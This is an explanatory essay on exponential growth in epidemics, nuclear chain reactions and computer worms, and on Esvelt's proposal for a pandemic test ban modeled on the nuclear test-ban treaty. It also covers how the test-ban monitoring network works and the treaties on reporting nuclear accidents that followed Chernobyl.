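Early in an epidemic, officials can estimate the growth rate from case counts, but estimating R also requires an assumption about the generation interval, as *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains. If cases double every three days, R is about 2.5 with a four-day interval and about 5 with a seven-day interval. To stop growth, a government must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections, which is 60% for the four-day interval and 80% for the seven-day one. The interval is also hard to measure. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* warns that the interval in outbreak data can differ from the underlying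 one.

### Why most introductions fail

Because R is an average, an outbreak can die out by chance even when R is well above 1. The first person infected may live alone, or recover before meeting anyone. Mathematicians model this as a branching process, in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases.

Let q be the probability that an outbreak started by one person eventually dies out. If that person infects n others, the outbreak ends only if all n of their chains end, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of n gives an equation for q. If the number of infections follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when everyone is equally infectious and chance does the rest, the equation is:

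q = e^(R(q − 1))

The equation always has the solution q = 1, but the extinction probability is its smallest non-negative solution, according to *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*. If R is 1 or less, that solution is 1, and extinction is certain. For R = 2, substituting q = 0 into the right-hand side and feeding each result back in gives 0.135, 0.177, 0.193, 0.199 and so on, settling at about 0.203. The first figure is the chance that the first person infects nobody, and the second is the chance that the chain has ended by the following generation. So when R = 2, about one introduction in five fails, and two thirds of those failures happen at the first step.

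Real epidemics are much less even than this. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* explains that a Poisson distribution often misses superspreading, where one person infects a great many others, because its variance equals its mean. Epidemiologists now commonly use a negative binomial distribution, which adds a parameter for dispersion. They usually call this parameter k, but it is written d here to distinguish it from the reactor's k. The smaller d is, the larger the share of infections caused by a few people. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* compared the numbers of imported and local cases in each affected country and estimated d at about 0.1, which implies that roughly 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread.

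The extinction equation then becomes:

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/d)^(−d)

With R still at 2 and d at 0.1, q rises from 0.20 to 0.89. Nearly three quarters of infected people infect nobody, so only one introduction in nine leads to a sustained outbreak.

With superspreading, the outbreaks that do take off start explosively. The average number of new cases in the tenth generation is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, under either distribution, counting failed outbreaks as zero. In the Poisson case, four fifths of outbreaks survive, and these average about 1,300 new cases. In the superspreading case, only 11% survive, and these average about 9,300. Their later growth is no faster, since R is the same, but it starts from a larger number of cases.

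Suppose five laboratory workers catch a virus with R = 2 and d = 0.1 on separate occasions, and nobody takes any precautions. The chance that all five introductions die out is 56%. Five such near misses would therefore provide almost no evidence that the virus was harmless.

### Fermi's pile and the delayed neutrons

Physicists had to cross the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction deliberately. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that a team at the University of Chicago built in layers and started on December 2, 1942. Every night they left indium foil near the centre and measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. From this they calculated a quantity that would reach zero when the pile became critical. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 25 at layer 51. The curve indicated that the pile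 would become critical at about layer 56, and the team stopped building at layer 57.

Well before that point, they had put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and any one strip could keep k below 1. With all of them out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. Fermi found the pile easy to hold steady by hand. The operator occasionally moved a strip one or two centimetres in or out, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure.

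A chain reaction could easily have been far too fast for this. What made it slow was a small share of late neutrons. When uranium-235 splits, 99.35% of the neutrons come out at once, and engineers call them prompt. The other 0.65% are delayed neutrons, which come from the fragments of the split nucleus about 13 seconds later on average. In a CANDU reactor a generation of prompt neutrons takes a thousandth of a second, so the average over all neutrons is:

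0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

Delayed neutrons make up fewer than one in a hundred, but they make the average generation 85 times longer. *CANDU Fundamentals* rounds the average generation time to a tenth of a second and works through an example in which a reactor is running at 60% of full power when k rises to 1.0005. In 100 seconds there are 1,000 generations, and 1.0005 to the power of 1,000 is 1.65, so power climbs to 99%. With prompt neutrons alone, the same rise would take one second, and even very fast shutdown systems need about that long to take effect.

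Delayed neutrons slow the growth of a chain reaction only while it depends on them. If k is below about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can't quite replace each generation, so growth has to wait for the delayed ones. Above that value, the reactor is "prompt critical" and the reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone. In an example from IAEA training material, k is 1.012 and a generation lasts 60 millionths of a second, so the number of neutrons would grow almost 500 million times in a tenth of a second. The Chernobyl reactor went prompt critical before it exploded. The margin before prompt criticality also depends on the fuel. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* gives a delayed share of only 0.21% for plutonium-239, about a third of the figure for uranium-235.

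### Spread before symptoms

The reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly, and the instruments showed a change in intensity almost immediately. Many epidemics grow quickly but are measured late, because infected people take days to feel ill and more days to get a test and appear in the statistics. If that delay is two weeks and cases double every 3.8 days, there are about 13 times as many infections as in the latest figures.

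Spread before symptoms does the most to hide growth, and it creates a threshold much like prompt criticality. Suppose health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. If a share s of transmission happens before symptoms, isolation reduces R to sR. Starting from R = 2.5, if the share is 10%, R falls to 0.25 and the outbreak dies out, but at 50% it falls only to 1.25 and the epidemic keeps growing. The threshold is s = 1/R, here 40%. Above it, isolating the sick cannot be enough, and a government has to trace and quarantine contacts, test people who feel well, or reduce contact among everybody.

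Ebola is well below that limit. *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* treats its spread before symptoms as uncommon. For COVID-19, the estimated share of spread from people without symptoms at the time is often around half, which is above the limit.

A long generation interval therefore offers protection only if someone can detect the cases. HIV spreads more slowly than influenza, yet it had reached several continents before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Delay also helps some malicious software avoid detection. Li and Knickerbocker, in *Functional Similarities between Computer Worms and Biological Pathogens*, describe CodeRedII, which lay dormant for 24 hours after infecting a machine. The delay made the original break-in harder to find in the logs and let the program infect more of a network before its activity revealed it.

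### Computer viruses and worms

In *Study of the antivirus patch testing problem through optimal control modeling*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trace the epidemic models that engineers apply to software back to the equations that Kermack and McKendrick wrote for infectious disease in 1927. They date the first models of malicious software, by Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, to between 1991 and 1993.

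In the IBM models described in *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), each infected computer has some chance per day of infecting another (the virus's birth rate) and some chance per day that its owner finds and removes the virus (the death rate). The virus can spread widely only if the birth rate is higher, so the ratio of the two corresponds to R. The IBM group also had six years of records from several hundred thousand office computers. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than a tenth had turned up in a real incident, and ten of them caused two thirds of the trouble. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold for spreading widely.

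Even successful computer viruses took months or years to become common. People mostly swapped floppy disks with the same few colleagues, so a virus soon ran out of nearby machines to infect, and the models showed that growth could then be roughly linear instead of exponential. The 1993 paper also found a remedy similar to contact tracing, which is to check the machines that exchange software with an infected one.

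A worm is a program that copies itself across a network, without floppy disks and with little or no help from a user. It can pick its next target at random from the whole internet. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, and at its peak it infected over 2,000 more every minute, according to CAIDA, an internet measurement group. An earlier version had spread much less, which CAIDA attributes to a seemingly minor difference between the two. Every copy of the earlier version worked through the same list of addresses, while each copy of the later one tried a different list.

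Slammer spread even faster in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in its first minute, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. Code Red had to wait for each target to answer, while Slammer fitted into a single packet and needed no reply, so only network capacity limited its speed. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 of them. Its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and airline flights, although it carried no destructive instructions.

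The formulas fit these events well. Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes at Slammer's early pace. Moore and colleagues found that the worm's scanning reached full strength in about three minutes. Code Red needed a little over 18 doublings, or 11 hours. Both worms then slowed, as epidemics do, because more and more of their attempts hit machines that were already infected or immune.

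| Process | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 6 hours |
| Reactor at k = 1.0005, prompt neutrons only | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds |
| The same reactor with delayed neutrons | 2.3 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fermi's pile, all cadmium out | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Epidemic with R = 2.5 and a five-day interval | 3.8 days | 38 days |

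Many network administrators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such fast worms had to be automatic. People can still help against slower worms. In *Contagion on the Internet*, Wassenaar and Blaser (2002) credit alerts sent out within hours with slowing the Nimda worm of September 2001. Protection against Slammer did not require a fast reaction either, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the outbreak.

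### Where the shared mathematics stops

R changes with people's behavior, although the discussion so far has treated it as a fixed property of the disease. People stay at home when they hear that a dangerous virus is about and go out again when the news improves, so R falls and rises with their mood as well as with official rules. Computer viruses are subject to a similar effect, but nuclear chain reactions are not. In early 1992, news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would wipe vast numbers of hard disks on March 6. White and colleagues describe people queuing around the block for anti-virus software. The disaster never came, and Michelangelo had not been very common to begin with, but the search turned up about three times as many infections with another virus, Stoned. For a few months afterwards, there were fewer reported incidents than before the scare.

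Viruses also evolve. With R = 2 and a five-day interval, cases double every five days, but a variant with the same R and a three-day interval doubles every three days and will soon outnumber the first. Other variants spread because they can infect people who were immune to earlier ones, as Omicron did. Worms change too. Li and Knickerbocker describe some that alter their own code as they spread, so that scanners don't detect them, without changing what they do. Code Red spread much further after somebody rewrote the way it picked its targets.

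People also don't mix equally. An average R of 2 may include one town where R is 4 and another where it is 0.5, and the outbreak will persist in the first. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* finds that the link between R and the growth rate depends on who meets whom. Computer infections spread unevenly too, both through IBM's floppy disks and in networks where most machines run one operating system and a few run another.

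The most important difference for policy is that engineers build a reactor to be controlled. Fermi's team chose the materials, measured k as they built the pile, and had cadmium control rods in place before it could sustain a chain reaction. Human contact has no such controls built in. In an account on the Nuclear Museum site, Fermi compared a chain reaction to a rubbish pile catching fire. That comparison fits an epidemic better than the Chicago pile, because a rubbish fire burns whatever people happen to have left there, and someone has to notice it before anyone can respond.

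### What growth implies for institutions

Unlike the Slammer worm, an epidemic spreads slowly enough for people to decide how to respond, but delay makes the response harder. If cases double every 3.8 days, waiting a week multiplies them by 3.6, so a team of contact tracers that could have managed 500 cases faces about 1,800. This is a strong argument for settling in advance who may act, on what evidence and with whose money. If a legislature starts debating those questions only after the first cases, cases will double several times before it finishes.

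Fermi's team automated its response more fully than any health agency could. Magnets held two safety rods out of the pile, and if the intensity passed a set limit, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in. This mechanism ended the first day's run at about half a watt. A false alarm would have done the team little harm, but one that automatically closed schools or borders would do much more. The same trade-off arises in computing. Blocking Slammer was harmless because the worm used a channel that carried little other important traffic. Moore and colleagues warn that if Slammer had used the channel for web pages, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm.

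Early action against a disease will often look like a false alarm, even when it is right. With R = 2 and strong superspreading, eight or nine introductions in ten would die out without any response. Responding to every introduction is still worthwhile if the response works and costs less than about 11% of what an uncontrolled epidemic would. But an official who does so will usually seem to have overreacted, and will probably lose their job unless the rules make clear beforehand that a successful policy will produce many apparent false alarms.

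The growth equations start from the first infection, so they are the same whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory or a terrorist. They therefore provide no basis for preferring a research ban to inspections or better surveillance of markets. Nor do they determine who should hold the delegated power. Those closest to the first cases, usually a local hospital or health department, can act fastest. But local officials answer to the government that will face travel bans if they raise the alarm, and a rule requiring action within two days is of little use if that government takes two weeks to report.

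## A test ban for experiments that identify pandemic viruses

Esvelt's pandemic test ban would act before the first case. It would stop scientists from showing that a particular virus could cause a pandemic, so that anyone who wanted to start one would not know which virus to choose. It is modeled on the nuclear test ban, which has ended almost all tests even though its main treaty has never come into force.

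### The nuclear treaties

Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group. Many early tests were in the open air and spread fallout over long distances. Public protest about the health effects led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain renounced nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

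Underground testing stayed legal, mainly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on the seismographs of the time, so the Americans wanted to inspect several suspicious sites on Soviet territory each year. The Soviets would accept only two or three visits. The treaty therefore covered the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and it needed no inspectors. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, notes that the nuclear powers kept developing new weapons through underground tests.

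The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each fission causes an average of at least one more (k ≥ 1). Weapons laboratories may still do experiments that stay below that threshold.

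A test ban slows weapons development because governments are reluctant to rely on a design that nobody has seen work. Esvelt wants to apply this connection between testing and confidence to viruses.

### How the network detects a test

The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, a network that will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. About nine tenths of them already work. More than half of the stations are seismic, which means they record shock waves travelling through the ground. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* lists 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Analysts work out where a wave started by comparing when it reached different stations. They can often tell an explosion from an earthquake because the two produce different mixtures of waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction,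 while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other.

Eleven hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record waves in the air too low for people to hear. None of these instruments can prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough conventional explosion produces much the same waves. For proof, the CTBTO relies on radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. About two weeks after North Korea's first test in 2006, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon.

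The CTBTO's monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. A government that wants to test a sizeable weapon must therefore assume that the world will know within hours.

### Testing policy in late 2026

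The CTBT takes effect only when it has been ratified by 44 named states, which helped negotiate it and had nuclear reactors at the time. By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the treaty still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after opponents argued that it would hold back the American arsenal while other countries cheated undetected.

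Until the treaty is in force, nobody can use the short-notice on-site inspections it provides for settling doubtful cases. This mattered in February 2026, when US officials accused China of secretly carrying out a small test near its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020, which China denies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes an American official who put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. Floyd (2026) replied that the network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that they were far below its threshold and nobody could tell from those data alone what had caused them. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a search of several geological databases found no seismic event at the site.

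Governments have been working around the lack of inspections. On September 30, the NNSA, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small tests (NNSA, 2026). Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) covers a six-week rehearsal, planned for October and November, for about 250 experts to practise an inspection they have no legal power to carry out. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relays reports that the two countries have discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first.

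The halt in testing has also come under political strain. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied that any were planned, and eleven months later there had been none. Russia has also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Still, North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, and its last test was in September 2017.

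The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. The United States and Russia had already learned a great deal from their earlier explosions and could use computers and smaller experiments to check that old designs still worked, so they lost relatively little by giving up tests.

### Esvelt's argument

Esvelt's 2022 case for a pandemic test ban has four main premises:

1. Nobody yet knows of a virus that would probably cause a new pandemic, and only a small group of laboratory experiments can turn a suspected threat into a credible one.
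2. Once a reputable laboratory publishes such a result, thousands of people could obtain the virus, and a few of them may want to kill as many people as possible.
3. The knowledge does little good, because it would not speed up vaccines and the virus in question will probably never reach people anyway.
4. Those who would misuse the knowledge mostly cannot produce it themselves, so a ban need bind only reputable laboratories.

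Esvelt calls the experiments "the virological equivalents of nuclear testing". He made the same comparison a year earlier in testimony to the US Congress. *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* argued that a hostile government could not threaten anyone with a virus without evidence that it would spread, just as nobody believes a country has nuclear weapons until it has tested one.

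When a government tests a nuclear weapon, other countries learn that it has a working bomb, but they don't get the design. When virologists publish a result, every reader learns the same thing, and because the genomes of most newly found viruses are public, the name of the virus may be the only information a reader lacked. One breach of a pandemic test ban could therefore do far more damage than one breach of the CTBT.

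Esvelt wavers over what to ban. In the body of his paper, the treaty would forbid scientists from sharing the results of these experiments, while his formal recommendation would forbid the experiments themselves worldwide. A ban only on sharing results would let governments do the work in secret. Esvelt opposes this because officials could hardly use a secret result to protect anyone, other countries would take the programme for weapons research, and secrets leak. He also prefers a new treaty to reinterpreting the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification and encourages the exchange of scientific information.

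Estimates of how many people could exploit a published result are rough. In his testimony, Esvelt estimated just over 5,000 people with doctorates, far fewer than the 30,000 in his 2022 paper. The argument holds for either number, because it requires only a few people who, like Endo of Aum Shinrikyo, have both the skill and the motive.

### Working through the numbers

Esvelt compares the danger of identifying a virus with the most good that identifying it could do. To estimate that benefit, he assumes that once scientists have identified a virus in the wild, health officials can always prevent it from spilling over into people, and he asks how many lives that would save.

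Esvelt thinks there are over a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses at any moment as there are severe natural pandemics in a typical century. If nature produces four pandemics a century, there are about 400 such viruses, and each has a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic in the next hundred years, or about 0.01% a year. Esvelt assumes that once a virus is publicly identified, the chance that somebody will deliberately release it is 1% a year, 100 times the natural risk. If natural and deliberate pandemics are equally deadly, identifying the virus would on average kill a hundred people for every one it could save.

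More generally, let p be the yearly chance of deliberate release and V the number of pandemic-capable viruses for each natural pandemic in a century. A typical virus has a natural chance of 1/(100V) a year, so:

deaths caused per death prevented = p ÷ 1/(100V) = 100 × p × V

| Yearly chance of deliberate release (p) | V = 10 | V = 100 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
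| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

With Esvelt's V of 100, identifying pandemic viruses saves as many people as it kills if the chance of release is one in 10,000 a year, and saves more than it kills if the chance is lower.

Neither input is well known. For V, Esvelt cites two studies that estimated how many viruses infect mammals, one at 320,000 or more and the other at about 40,000. Neither counted the viruses that could cause a pandemic. In his testimony, Esvelt guessed that there were "only a few hundred". With 300 viruses and four pandemics a century, V is 75 and the ratio falls only to 75, so his guess would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

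The estimated chance of release matters more, because it could plausibly be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Esvelt calls 1% "quite conservative" and supports it with the historical examples of Endo and the American bomber Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who wrote about the power of biotechnology. These examples show that the chance isn't zero, but not whether it is 1% or 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, but their forecast was for the current world, in which, according to Esvelt, no suitable virus is publicly known. A 0.3% chance of release for a single identified virus would still give a ratio of 30.

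The genome of the 1918 influenza virus has been public since 2005, and nobody is known to have released the virus deliberately. This is only weak evidence that a release is unlikely, because even if the chance had been 1% every year, there would still have been an 81% probability of no release in 21 years. Esvelt also thinks the 1918 virus would be unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because most people have some immunity to related viruses. Potential attackers may have held off for the same reason.

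Two simplifications in the calculation bias the ratio in opposite directions. The assumption that identification always prevents spillover greatly overstates the benefit of the research. If identification prevented one natural pandemic in ten, the ratio would rise from 100 to 1,000. The calculation also uses the natural risk of an average virus, whereas virologists study viruses they find in farm animals, in markets or in bats that live near villages, which may be much more likely than average to infect people. If such a virus's natural chance were 20 times the average, or 0.2% a year, the ratio would drop from 100 to 5. With both corrections, it would be 50.

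The case against identifying an obscure virus from a remote cave is strong, even if Esvelt has overestimated the number of potential terrorists several times over. It is weaker for a virus that already infects poultry workers. The formula also leaves out laboratory accidents, which Esvelt would count against the research, and what scientists learn from one virus about its relatives.

Esvelt expects identifying a second pandemic virus to roughly double the chance of a deliberate pandemic, although attackers would eventually reach the limit of what they could produce. Ten viruses, each with a 1% annual chance of being used, would mean about one deliberate pandemic every ten years, more than twice the rate of natural pandemics. The same ten viruses would have caused a natural pandemic about once in a thousand years.

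### Whether only experiments can identify a virus

Nuclear history gives some reason to think a weapon can be credible without a test. Most governments believe Israel has nuclear weapons, although it has never openly tested one. South Africa built six bombs without a full test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design, because the physicists trusted its simple mechanism.

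Biologists have no virus they can trust in that way. They cannot calculate from basic principles how well a virus would spread between people, so they depend on experiments more than bomb designers did. Even a positive laboratory result only raises the probability that a virus would spread well. If the experiments predicted poorly, publishing them would be less dangerous but also less useful by about the same proportion, so the ratio would remain about 100, with fewer lives at stake on both sides.

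A ban could not stop people from learning in other ways that a virus might cause a pandemic. When a virus starts to spread between people, its potential becomes clear, and health agencies have to tell the public. Anyone can read about H5N1 bird flu, which has been spreading among American dairy cattle since at least 2024 and has infected farm workers. A pandemic test ban would mostly limit information about viruses that have not yet attracted attention, and the arithmetic is also clearest for those viruses.

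Computer prediction is a more serious challenge. In 2022 Esvelt wrote that programs could not yet predict whether a virus was pandemic-capable, and would struggle to do so without data from the experiments that the treaty would ban. Biological AI has improved a lot since then. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, but they had to test about 300 designs to find the 16 that worked. Infecting bacteria in a dish is also much simpler than spreading through a human population, where immunity and behaviour affect the outcome.

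If a program could reliably identify dangerous viruses from public genomes, a ban on experiments would no longer keep them secret. Until then, such programs are another reason for the ban. A model learns from experimental results, so a result published today may improve predictions about many other viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model released in February 2025, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data for safety reasons. But anyone can download the model and train it further, so the precaution works only while the missing data are hard to get.

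Esvelt partly anticipated this. He wanted governments to regulate viruses computationally designed from a controlled virus as strictly as the original. A treaty drafted now would also have to deal with datasets and published predictions, which are harder to define than experiments. AI has advanced so fast in 2026 that identifying pandemic viruses may not require experiments for long. Esvelt asks only for a delay, to give governments time to install better air disinfection, stockpile good respirators and set up early detection. A ban that worked for five years would be worth having if governments used that time to put these defenses in place.

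### What virus hunting is for

Virologists who favour looking for dangerous viruses want to prevent pandemics. They argue that if health officials knew which viruses in which animals could infect people, they could change how people handle those animals, test the people most exposed, and start developing vaccines and drugs. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for the best-known attempt, the PREDICT programme, which ran from 2009 to 2020 and found more than 900 new viruses. In 2018 its supporters proposed a Global Virome Project to catalogue most of the unknown viruses in mammals and birds, at a cost of over a billion dollars.

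Some of this work has helped. Before COVID-19, researchers had tested the drug remdesivir against bat coronaviruses and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, so doctors had a candidate treatment in early 2020. The drug helped only modestly. Vaccine designers gained more from years of research on the MERS virus, but doctors had found that virus in a patient, not by searching wildlife.

Esvelt doubts that prediction would speed up vaccines. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, so advance notice of the virus would have saved almost no design time. Clinical trials took most of the year, and developers can't test whether a vaccine protects people against a virus that nobody has caught, short of deliberately infecting volunteers. With early identification, a company could complete the first safety trials in advance, but a prototype vaccine for each family of viruses would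 give most of this benefit, and making one doesn't require knowing which virus in the family is the most dangerous.

Influenza is the best counterexample to Esvelt's claim that the benefits are small. The WHO and the US CDC regularly assess animal influenza viruses for pandemic risk, partly on laboratory evidence, and the results help governments decide which vaccines to prepare. In 2024 Finland began offering a bird flu vaccine to people who work with poultry and fur animals. A ban with no exceptions would make such decisions harder. Influenza is unusual, though, because manufacturers already have a system for turning a new strain into a vaccine, and negotiators could exempt influenza from the ban or restrict who sees the results.

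Virologists also disagree about the value of prediction. Esvelt cites Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, specialists in how viruses evolve, who argued for spending on surveillance instead. They reasoned that there are so many animal viruses that researchers will probably miss the one that matters, while surveillance of people who live and work near animals would catch whichever virus crossed over. Esvelt told Congress that scientists had spent well over $100 million searching for pandemic viruses without finding a truly credible threat.

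The dispute was most intense over DEEP VZN (Discovery and Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses), a five-year, $125 million programme that USAID announced in October 2021, with Washington State University in charge. The plan was to collect more than 800,000 samples in up to 12 countries, find perhaps 10,000 new viruses, and study in the laboratory those that seemed most threatening to people. Esvelt testified two months later. He asked Congress to move such programmes' money from laboratory characterization to early warning, not to cancel them, and he praised their work on how people come into contact with wild animals.

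USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, well before its five years were up. The *BMJ* reported the closure that September and described warnings from White House officials and others that the work might set off an outbreak. The largest project of the kind Esvelt feared therefore stopped without a treaty, because one funder changed its mind. The closure went further than he had proposed, ending the sampling as well as the experiments, but a new administration or another country could start a similar programme. In 2025 the US government closed USAID itself and cancelled most of its projects, including much of the disease surveillance that critics of virus hunting had wanted to expand.

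Esvelt would instead spend the money on giving communities at high risk of spillover the means to sequence a new pathogen within one day of detecting an outbreak. Within ten days, they would have 100,000 rapid tests and 100,000 doses of a trial vaccine for the people around the first cases. Unlike a catalogue of viruses, this plan would work against a virus that nobody had predicted, but it would be much harder to carry out than a ban.

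### Thousands of laboratories and no seismic signal

A nuclear test requires fissile material and usually a state to pay for it. Thousands of laboratories could do the kind of experiment Esvelt would ban, and instruments could not detect it from a distance. If the CTBT works because cheating can be detected, a pandemic test ban seems to lack that treaty's most important feature.

Esvelt replies that an underground explosion is hard to fake, whereas anybody can invent laboratory data. If a rogue government or an extremist group announced that it had found a pandemic virus, nobody would have reason to believe it until a respected laboratory repeated the work, which the treaty would forbid. The treaty would therefore only need to restrain "reputable but security-naive parties", who have careers to protect and generally obey the law. It would not need to detect every secret experiment.

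A test ban would protect against blackmail better than against murder, because only blackmailers need to convince others that their virus works. If a little-known laboratory published genuine results, a group determined to kill people might gamble on them even if most scientists ignored them. The treaty would still reduce this danger, because genuine results would be mixed with worthless ones and an attacker would have trouble telling them apart.

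Governments could also cheat. A pandemic virus has little strategic value for most of them, but Esvelt acknowledges that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme against its own interests. A test ban would provide no way to detect such a programme, and one theft or leak could undo the ban's benefits.

Monitoring is less of a problem if the treaty concentrates on publication. The most dangerous violations would be results that thousands of strangers could read, and the treaty's enforcers could read them too. But they would find out too late. When North Korea tests a bomb, other governments can impose sanctions and nobody else gains a weapon, but nobody can withdraw the name of a pandemic-capable virus once it has circulated. Enforcement would have to come before publication, through the funders who approve projects, the institutions that supervise them and the journals that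 review the papers.

Negotiators would also have to define precisely what they were banning. Governments still argue about very small nuclear tests, even though the nuclear powers agree on a physical definition of a test, and virology has no equally clear definition to use. During COVID-19, laboratories had to find out quickly whether vaccines still worked against each new variant, and a loosely worded ban on studying how viruses evade immunity might have stopped them. Limiting the ban to viruses that are not already spreading among people would avoid this problem. Esvelt estimates that experiments to identify pandemic viruses make up considerably less than 1% of virology, so a ban would directly affect little research. But scientists in neighbouring fields would still need to know whether it covered their work, and many would avoid legitimate research if they could not tell.

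The number of laboratories matters less than the number of governments that fund them, which is far smaller. By Esvelt's count, fewer than a dozen powerful nations have funded research that seeks to identify pandemic-class viruses. All of them would have to take part, since a single credible publication from a country outside the treaty could defeat its purpose. But the treaty would not need the CTBT's rule that 44 states must ratify before anyone is bound. Each government could refuse to fund the experiments as soon as it signed, and those refusals alone would affect most of the laboratories whose results other scientists would believe.

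## International inspection and accident notification on the nuclear model

A pandemic test ban would not stop a virus from passing from animals to people, or a government from hiding the first cases. For those problems, reformers have looked to the IAEA's inspectors and to the treaties that followed the Chernobyl disaster. The best-known comparison is in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (May 2021). Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the review at the WHO's request. The panel called COVID-19 "the 21st century's Chernobyl moment" because it had shown how serious the threat was and that heads of government now had to act, "not because a disease outbreak is like a nuclear accident".

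The Panel was using Chernobyl to raise alarm, which requires only a loose analogy. Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) quotes an explanation, from a public discussion of the report, that the aim was to create the political will to make this pandemic the last. But the Panel also wanted the WHO to have powers much like those of nuclear inspectors. The WHO would get short-notice access to outbreak sites, samples of the pathogen and standing visas for its experts, and could publish information about outbreaks without waiting for a government's approval.

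Nuclear safeguards, which rely on inspectors, predate the Chernobyl accident. The regime that followed the accident relies on governments to report accidents and review each other's safety. People who cite Chernobyl in this debate often treat the two regimes as one.

### Notification and peer review

Reactor four at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on April 26, 1986, and Moscow told no other government. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes ruled out a leak of their own and concluded from the wind that the source was probably in the Soviet Union. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a short statement admitting an accident.

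After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, experts drafted two treaties in about four weeks, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that have them. Under the first, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government must immediately tell the IAEA and any country at risk about an accident that could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. It must say when and where the accident happened and what it knows about the release. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to this convention, including the WHO.

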